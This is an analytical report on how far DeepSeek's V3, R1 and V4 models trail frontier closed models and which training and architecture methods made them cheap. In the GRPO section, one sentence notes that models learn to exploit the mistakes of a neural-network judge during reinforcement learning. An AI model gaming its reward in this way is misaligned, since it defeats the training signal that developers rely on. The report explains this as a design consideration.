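DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's leading model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledged that V3 was slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering and behind both models at recalling facts in English, although it beat both at recalling facts in Chinese. V3 scored higher than o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the MATH-500 problems.

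On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1, above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129.4) and just below the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.4). It also scores above Llama 3.1 405B (129.1), which took more than 11 times as much training compute. The finding that V3 got similar scores with much less compute therefore does not depend on DeepSeek's choice of tests.

But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were no longer the frontier. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full version of o1 in December, nine days before V3. Unlike V3, both o1 models reason at length before answering. V3 was close to the best models that don't do this, but almost 10 points behind the best model overall.

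R1 was DeepSeek's competitor to o1, and the two were almost level on the scores DeepSeek reported. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored between o1-preview (136.0) and o1 (142.8). The table therefore lists a lag of 34 days, which becomes 46 days if counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 5 December.

Another tracker gives a lag almost four times as long. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who works on language models, tracks open-weight models on a fixed early version of the Artificial Analysis index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), which summarizes a Japanese news article about his project, gives R1's lag as 130 days. That is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1, so o1-preview presumably scored at least as high as R1 on his index. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored about 4 points higher than o1-preview.

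*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 did less well on WeirdML, an independent benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and was the first really capable open reasoning model, but it "did not actually catch up". It still followed much faster than earlier open models, which had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 for coding. This is surely an exaggeration, but most benchmarks of early 2025 were short questions with checkable answers, and a model could match o1 on those and still be much less useful for a task that takes an hour. One to four months is a fair summary of R1's lag on tests, but its lag in practical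 use may have been longer.

### V4 and the estimates of 2026

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the larger version, V4 Pro, was trained with about three times V3's compute. This time the company estimated its own lag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but marginally worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, V4 Pro was close to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

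The US government's evaluation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the standards agency NIST, tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. CAISI judged that, based only on DeepSeek's published scores, V4 Pro would be level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was therefore longer than its published scores implied.

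CAISI's method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that

P(model i solves task j) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, released the day before V4, scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, these figures imply a success rate of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

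Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the frontier since January. Its October 2025 estimate was an average of three months and about 7 points. V4 Pro had no ECI score in the May data.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested only cyber skills, using 70 short tasks that each cover a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking encryption. It found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, a lag of five months, and GLM-5.2 comparable to models released four months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, instead uses the same results to place V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag 5 to 8.5 months.

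AISI also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can stall from a lack of either cyber skill or long-term planning.

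| Estimate | Model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro | benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro | reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | simulated networks | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | nine benchmarks in five areas | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | best open models | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
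| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cyber benchmarks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka's tracker | Kimi K3.1 Pro | fixed index, December 2026 | 64 days |

None of these estimates puts a low-cost model level with the frontier. Forecasts for the end of 2026 pointed to a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to about nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips abroad and American companies were making their models harder to distil.

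### How uneven one model can be

A single lag for V4 Pro hides large differences between skills. These are some of the results that CAISI obtained, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
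| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 | none |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |

In competition mathematics, V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 and close to GPT-5.5. These tests can no longer separate strong models, because they all score above 90%. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hacking challenges as V4 Pro, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's figure from a subset of the tasks. Since V4 Pro nearly matched the leaders in mathematics and science, most of its eight-month lag must come from the other three areas.

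V4 Pro, like V3, is weak at factual recall. DeepSeek reports that it narrowed the gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model on knowledge tests, but still trailed it. Model size may be one reason. V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters to V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion, matched the larger model on reasoning tasks when DeepSeek let it think for longer, but it did worse on knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size. Longer reasoning can help a model solve a mathematics problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. V4 Pro is stronger on long documents, and it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with inputs of up to a million tokens.

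Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. It performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the unevenness, but also reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2.

### Why the estimates disagree

How close V4 Pro appears to the frontier depends a good deal on the mix of skills tested. It is almost at the frontier in test suites made up mostly of mathematics and science questions, and far behind in those made up mostly of long tasks with tools. CAISI gave its five areas equal weight and fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, so it did not choose benchmarks based on V4 Pro's scores. Another evaluator could reasonably have chosen a different set of five areas.

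CAISI might also have an interest in finding that Chinese models are further behind, since NIST describes its work on them as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan. DeepSeek has an interest in showing a smaller gap. CAISI is unlikely to have run DeepSeek's model badly, because it reproduced the company's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

Changes to an index also affect the measured gap. In November 2026, after Artificial Analysis had revised its method, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, or 28% less. On the old version that Raschka kept fixed, the same models scored 368 and 337, a difference of 8%. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the change to new tests on which Chinese models did worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

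A limit on how much text a model can write before answering can affect its score, especially if the model gains accuracy by reasoning at length. CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum thinking setting but capped agentic tasks at 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. So token limits probably explain little of the lag, at least in cyber.

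It would also be fair to compare the models at equal cost instead of equal token limits. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro at advertised prices. The same budget would therefore cover about 45 attempts by V4 Pro for each attempt by Opus 4.5, and none of the lags in the table account for this.

Even the wording of a prompt can affect scores. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and noted that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on any of the mathematics tests.

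Estimates also differ in how they define catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this lenient rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, much closer to CAISI's figure.

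The lag also depends on when it is measured. CAISI, AISI and Raschka measure it when a model comes out, but it then grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released it, and by 3 December 2026 the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period, so its figure includes this growth.

All of these estimates use release or announcement dates, not the dates when the laboratories first had the models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it to developers until April 2025, 117 days later. A lag counted from the second date would be almost four months shorter. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may be too low. DeepSeek also holds models for a time before release, since it used a version of R1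 to train V3 before releasing either. Nobody outside the companies can say how much larger the gap between internal dates is than the gap between release dates.

### Did the cheaper models train for the test?

Developers can raise a model's scores on public benchmarks by training on problems that closely resemble the test questions, or by keeping the version of the model that happens to score best. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. If this inflates the scores of cheaper models more than those of expensive ones, the cheaper models are further behind the frontier and less efficient than they appear.

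The usual way to check is to compare results on public tests with results on tests that developers have not seen. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 points on PortBench, CAISI's private test of similar skills. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

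GPT-5.4 mini's results weaken the evidence that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to the public test. OpenAI's small, cheap model scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. Either OpenAI tuned its small model to the public test as much as DeepSeek did, or PortBench is harder in a way that separates large models from small ones. In the second case, V4 Pro's low PortBench score is a sign of real weakness on difficult work, and its SWE-Bench Verified score is not necessarily inflated. In both cases V4 Pro is further behind than its public scores suggest, but only the first would mean that DeepSeek trained for the test.

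*How far behind are open models*, a broader study by the people who run WeirdML, reached a similar result. It compared the gap between open and closed models on public benchmarks with the gap on a separate set of private ones, and found that the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The trend over time was essentially the same in both sets, so public scores are still useful for judging whether open models are catching up. The study describes its data as imperfect and the best available with medium effort.

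Epoch AI thinks the pattern is real and probably arises because developers of open models work harder on public benchmarks. Its newer results fit this explanation. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on Epoch's own test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with an average of four months on the general index in May. But the test covers one narrow skill, and many open models are weaker with images for reasons unrelated to benchmark tuning.

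The main reply is that private tests can be unfair to open models. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run these models through other hosting companies instead of the developer. Some of these hosts run compressed or badly configured versions, which score lower. The WeirdML study raises this point itself, but adds that Epoch AI, the evaluation group METR and its own team choose their hosts carefully.

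The reply does not work for CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro lagged by eight months, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it rented. If the factor of two from the WeirdML study also held for Epoch AI's index, the index's four-month average lag would become nearly eight, close to CAISI's estimate. The agreement is suggestive, but the factor comes from a different set of models and benchmarks. A lag of five to eight months for V4 Pro fits the independent evidence better than the two months implied by DeepSeek's published scores.

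## Which technical changes got more out of each chip?

DeepSeek and Meta both published the design, size and training time of their large models, so V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are the best-documented pair for this question. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters on every token, while V3 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters on each token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | V3 | Ratio |
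|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used on each token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Tokens in pre-training | about 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.8e25 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.66 million (H800) | 11.6 |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.4e14 | 3.4e14 | 1.0 |

Meta used only about 5% more text than DeepSeek, so nearly all of the elevenfold gap in compute comes from the number of parameters each token passes through. The gap in GPU-hours is also about elevenfold.

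More surprisingly, the last row shows that DeepSeek's chips did no more arithmetic per second than Meta's. If Meta's hours include any work besides pre-training, Meta's chips were slightly faster. Yet DeepSeek worked hard to keep its chips busy and did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. That work on chip speed probably did little more than offset the delays that a mixture-of-experts design causes. V3 was cheap to train because its design needed less arithmetic.

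### How much of the gap is due to sparsity

The ratio explains why V3's training run took less arithmetic, but not why V3 still scored well. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would have taken about as much compute to train on the same text and would almost certainly have been much weaker. Measuring how much compute sparsity saves at equal quality would require training a dense model to match V3, using V3's data and other methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains no such experiment.

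The two models were also trained on different data. Before post-training, they were almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. On the Pile, a public collection of documents, V3 scored 0.548 bits per byte and Llama 0.542 (lower is better). V3 was ahead on all nine code and mathematics tests that DeepSeek ran, for example by 61.6 to 49.0 on the MATH competition problems. Llama was ahead on reading comprehension, by 56.8 to 51.3 on the harder version of the RACE test. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in V3's training text, so part of V3's lead on the code and mathematics tests probably comes from its data rather than its design.

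V3 also compares well with smaller dense models that took more compute to train. Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That took about 7.8e24 FLOP, or 2.4 times V3's compute, yet V3 scored higher on most tests. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and scored well below it. It attributes the gap to design improvements that the Llama model lacked, and suspects that DeepSeek's data was also better.

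V3's methods and data together therefore cut training compute by at least a factor of two compared with good dense models of the same year, and by a factor of about eleven compared with Llama 3.1 405B. Sparsity probably accounts for the largest part of the saving, but nobody has published an experiment that measures its share.

### Experts and load balancing

In 58 of V3's 61 layers, each token passes through one expert shared by all tokens and 8 of 256 routed experts. Epoch AI calculates that the routed experts hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses 8/256 of those 653 billion, or about 20 billion, and the shared experts, attention and other parts bring the total used per token to 37 billion.

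The model computes an affinity score between the token and each expert, then picks the 8 experts with the highest scores. Without correction, it tends to keep picking the same few experts, so the chips that hold the others are underused and most of the parameters get little training. Earlier mixture-of-experts models added a penalty for imbalance, called an auxiliary loss, to the training objective, but a strong penalty hurts the model by pulling training away from predicting text.

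DeepSeek's alternative gives each expert i a bias bᵢ and adds it to the affinity score sᵢ. The model sends the token to expert i if

sᵢ + bᵢ is among the 8 highest values.

After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the token goes to. The weight given to each chosen expert's output still depends on the original score, so the correction interferes less with learning. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

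DeepSeek tested the change with an ablation, an experiment that swaps or removes one component and keeps the rest the same. On a model with 229 billion total parameters, the bias method raised the score on HumanEval, a short programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3. It also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, but the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain comes from. DeepSeek trained models with about a billion parameters in three ways and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

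| Balancing method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Penalty calculated within each text | 2.258 |
| Bias method | 2.253 |
| Penalty calculated over a whole batch of texts | 2.253 |

The old kind of penalty did as well as the new method when DeepSeek calculated it over a whole batch. The benefit therefore comes from letting experts specialise, some in code and others in encyclopedia articles, as long as the load evens out across many texts.

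The improvement is also tiny, at about 0.2%. In its tests of 8-bit training, DeepSeek treated differences below 0.25% as normal randomness. But the gain was about the same at 3 billion parameters, and the larger model's text prediction improved by 0.6%, so the gain is probably real. Most of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design itself, and the balancing makes that design work without much loss of quality.

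### Memory for attention

Attention is the part of a Transformer in which each token uses information from the tokens before it. When a model writes an answer, its software stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them for each new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory.

Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, with 128 numbers each. A standard design would store

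2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers for each token in each layer. V3 stores 512, plus 64 that record the token's position, for a total of 576. Its cache is about 57 times smaller than that of a standard design with the same heads.

V3's method of saving memory requires extra arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, its attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile because memory often limits how fast a chip can generate text.

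This method mostly makes V3 cheaper to use. Pre-training does not need the cache because the model processes each training text all at once, but reinforcement learning does because the model has to write out its answers. DeepSeek also reported in its V2 paper that latent attention scored better than two common ways of shrinking the cache, but Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust that comparison.

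### 8-bit arithmetic

A chip multiplies numbers faster when they have fewer bits. V3's training software does its large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic, in 8 bits. In theory this doubles their speed compared with 16 bits, and it also reduces the memory needed for intermediate results. DeepSeek kept 16 or 32 bits for the steps most sensitive to small errors, including attention, the choice of experts and the final output.

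Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so the software has to scale numbers to fit. If it scales a large table of numbers together, one extreme value makes the scale too coarse to preserve small differences between the others. DeepSeek scales small groups separately, either 128 intermediate results or a block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an extreme value affects only its own group.

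Another problem is that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. The chip can do this while it starts on the next multiplication, so it loses little time.

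DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two models, one about the size of V2 and one about the size of its smaller version, for roughly a trillion tokens each. The losses stayed within 0.25% of each other, which is good evidence that 8-bit training did not make the model worse. The V3 report gives only a theoretical doubling of speed, so the time saved in practice is unknown.

### Hiding the traffic between chips

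DeepSeek found that sending tokens between V3's experts, which sit on different chips, would take about as long as the computation. If the chips did one and then the other, they would spend about half their time waiting.

Training runs forward through the layers to make a prediction, then backward to work out how to correct the parameters. DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, staggers parts of the forward pass on one group of texts with parts of the backward pass on another, so that one computes while the other sends data. It also feeds work into the chain of chips from both ends, which shortens the idle periods at the start and finish. DeepSeek says the overlap keeps nearly all of the communication from adding to training time.

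Each chip sets aside 20 of its 132 processing units, or 15%, to handle data transfers. If communication would otherwise take as long as computation, overlapping the two perfectly would halve the total time. Losing 15% of the units for computation reduces the best possible speed-up from 2 times to about 1.7 times.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit its network. The links between chips in one server carry 160 gigabytes per second, but the links between servers carry only 50, so V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow links once per server, then travels over the fast links to the right chips.

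In the first table, V3's chips and Llama's ran at equal rates. Without the overlap and the 8-bit arithmetic, V3's would probably have run much slower, and the saving in GPU-hours would have been much smaller than the saving in FLOP.

### Predicting two tokens at once

An ordinary language model learns by predicting the next token at each position in the text. With multi-token prediction, V3 also predicts the token after that, using one extra layer, so each position gives two training signals for not much more arithmetic. DeepSeek gave the second prediction less weight than the first, at 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that.

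In DeepSeek's ablations, the extra prediction raised the larger test model's HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and its GSM8K score from 72.3 to 74.0, while its MMLU score fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Its loss on the Pile barely changed, from 0.658 bits per byte to 0.657, so the model was hardly any better at predicting the next token. The gains were mostly on tests where the model has to write out a solution. DeepSeek suggests that looking further ahead may help a model plan.

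After training, developers can delete the extra layer without changing how the model runs, or keep it to generate text faster. If they keep it, the model predicts two tokens at a time and checks the second, which is right 85% to 90% of the time. DeepSeek reports that V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast this way.

### Savings in training and savings in use

The methods that made V3 cheap to train overlap only in part with those that make it cheap to use.

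| Method | Saving in training | Saving in use | DeepSeek's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | about 11 times less arithmetic than Llama 3.1 405B | similar reduction per token | none against a dense model |
| Bias-based balancing | slightly better model for the same compute | none directly | ablations at several sizes |
| Latent attention | little in pre-training, some in reinforcement learning | cache about 57 times smaller | ablation in the V2 paper |
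| 8-bit arithmetic | up to twice the speed on most operations | less memory | loss within 0.25% of 16-bit |
| DualPipe | at most about 1.7 times the speed | none | no timing of a full run |
| Multi-token prediction | better model for one extra layer | about 1.8 times the writing speed | ablations at two sizes |

Mixture of experts helps most in both columns, but its savings when the model is in use depend on having many customers. DeepSeek spreads V3 over at least 320 chips to generate text, with each chip holding a single expert. With few requests, most of those chips would sit idle. The V3 report lists this minimum setup size as a limitation because small teams may struggle to afford it.

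### Why R1's reinforcement learning was cheap

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the preliminary version of R1, with group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. At each step the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 answers to each. A program scores the answers, and each answer's score then becomes an "advantage" relative to the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

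Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. A cap limits how much an update can gain from changing any one token's probability. A penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

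The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model called a critic to predict how well an answer should score. The critic is usually as large as the main model. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with the group average, which saves the compute and memory a critic would need.

The scoring also took little compute. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format. A program can check the answer against the known solution or, for code, by running tests. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes and retraining the judge takes a lot of compute.

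During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for using a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the scores.

GRPO only works if the model sometimes succeeds. When all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the chip time spent writing them teaches the model nothing. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that the 16 answers include both right and wrong ones is

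1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

| Chance of a right answer (p) | Share of questions that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 15.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

The first row uses R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME. A base model that got only 1% of answers right would have to write about six times as many answers to learn from the same number of questions. The effect is steep, but real questions vary in difficulty, so these figures show only its direction.

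Epoch AI gives the same reason why a good base model matters so much in reinforcement learning, and concluded that most of the difficulty in making R1 was having a strong, cheap and fast one. R1 added only about 5% to V3's GPU-hours, but this is weak evidence that reasoning models in general are cheap, because a laboratory that started from a worse model would have paid more and might have failed.

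### What V4 added

V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. The main change in both is the attention mechanism, which DeepSeek redesigned for very long inputs.

V4 alternates between two kinds of compressed attention. One merges the stored entries of every 4 tokens into one block and uses only the most relevant blocks (1,024 in V4 Pro). The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries. With a million-token input, ordinary attention uses a million entries for each new token, while the second kind uses about 7,800. Both kinds also keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

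*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters. V4 Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache. These savings matter most for agents. The Hugging Face post *DeepSeek-V4* explains that an agent adds the result of every tool it uses to its input, then has to look back over all of it for each new token it writes.

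Most of these savings disappear with short inputs. V4 Pro has a third more active parameters than V3.2, so it probably needs more arithmetic per token for a question of a few hundred words. The compressed attention also did little to reduce the computation needed for pre-training, because DeepSeek started training on stretches of about 4,000 tokens and turned on block selection only after lengthening them to 64,000.

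Two other changes were meant to improve what the model learns from each training step. One was to the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. V3 used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. V4 mostly uses Muon, which treats a whole table of parameters as a unit and evens out the update so that a few strong directions of change don't dominate. DeepSeek says that models learn faster and more stably with Muon.

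The other change is to the connections between layers. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the whole network. Hyper-connections use four running totals and mix them with learned weights. In a deep network, unrestricted mixing can amplify the signal at every layer until training breaks down. DeepSeek prevents this by keeping the weights in the mixing matrix non-negative and making each row and column add up to 1. After optimisation, this design adds 6.7% to the time of a training stage.

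V4's report has no ablation section like V3's, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much Muon or the hyper-connections contributed. The best evidence is a comparison of whole models, in which DeepSeek tested the base models of V4 Flash and V3.2 in the same way on 24 benchmarks. V4 Flash, with about a third of V3.2's active parameters, scored higher on 17 and lower on 6, and DeepSeek counts the other as a tie.

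That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency for each token a customer buys. The gain in training was much smaller, because V4 Flash was trained on more than twice as much text as V3. By the usual formula, its pre-training took about 2.5e24 FLOP, three quarters of V3's. V4 Flash also scored lower than V3 on some tests, including BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where it scored 56.8 and V3 scored 63.9.

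V4 was also harder to train than V3. Its loss repeatedly spiked, even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, and the way the model chose experts seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model. This slowed training by about 20%, so DeepSeek did it only for a while after each spike.

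DeepSeek does report a measured speed-up for running the finished model. It combined an expert layer's communication and computation into one program that works through the experts in small waves, so data for the next wave arrives while the chip works on the current one. This ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing software on general workloads, and up to 1.96 times as fast when response time mattered most. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

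### How much of this was new?

Most of the ideas in V3 were public before DeepSeek trained it, and several came from DeepSeek itself.

| Method | Origin |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | public research since at least 2017; DeepSeek published its version, with many small experts, in January 2024 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |
| GRPO | an earlier DeepSeek paper, 2024 |
| Multi-token prediction | adapted from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues |
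| 8-bit training | earlier research; DeepSeek claims the first success on a very large model |
| Bias-based balancing | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| DualPipe | DeepSeek, building on earlier scheduling methods |
| Muon | other researchers, 2024 and 2025 |
| Hyper-connections | other researchers, 2025; DeepSeek added the restriction on mixing |

Epoch AI noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's technical components gradually over the previous year. V3 mainly combined tested parts at a larger scale. Press used standard formulas to estimate V3's compute, came close to the reported figure, and sees no sign that V3's design departs from the usual scaling laws.

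Outsiders can't tell whether these methods were new to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies publish little about how they build their models. In its comparison of models, the V3 report gives the design and number of parameters for every open model but leaves both blank for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Press likewise writes that the details of the largest commercial models are "hard to come by". The three companies may have used sparse experts, low-precision training and compressed attention for years, or they may have learned some of it from DeepSeek's papers.

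If the closed laboratories already had these methods, V3 shows that DeepSeek had caught up with them, and publishing the report mainly helped smaller companies. If they did not, the report gave every laboratory a way to get more from its chips, including those with far more of them. DeepSeek has also drawn on OpenAI's work. V4 limits extreme values in its expert layers with a technique for which DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication.

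Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B shows that DeepSeek's methods were far ahead of the ones Meta used for its largest model. It cannot show whether they were ahead of the best practice of the time, because Llama is an open model with a dense design and Meta may not have been close to that practice.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's best guess, based on comparing V3 with the models OpenAI and Anthropic had released, was that DeepSeek was about six months behind those companies in software efficiency. If that was right, the leading American labs could have trained a model like V3 at the same cost by about mid-2024.

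This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's own estimate that GPT-4o took 3 to 15 times V3's compute for similar scores. But GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and OpenAI's methods may have improved a good deal in that time. The GPT-4o estimate also spans a fivefold range, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the later models took. The six-month figure is therefore an informed guess and could be too long or too short.

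## How much of the saving comes from arriving later?

The compute needed to reach a given score falls every year as laboratories find better methods and training data. A laboratory that trained a model in late 2024 should have needed less compute than one that reached the same score in early 2023, even if its engineers were no better. The RAND commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described V3 as a "GPT-4-level model" whose reported cost challenged assumptions about frontier AI. But GPT-4 was 21 months old when V3 came out, so DeepSeek would have saved some compute just by training later.

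### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

The best-known version of this argument is Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from late January 2025. His numbers are worth checking because he is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend the export controls that DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine.

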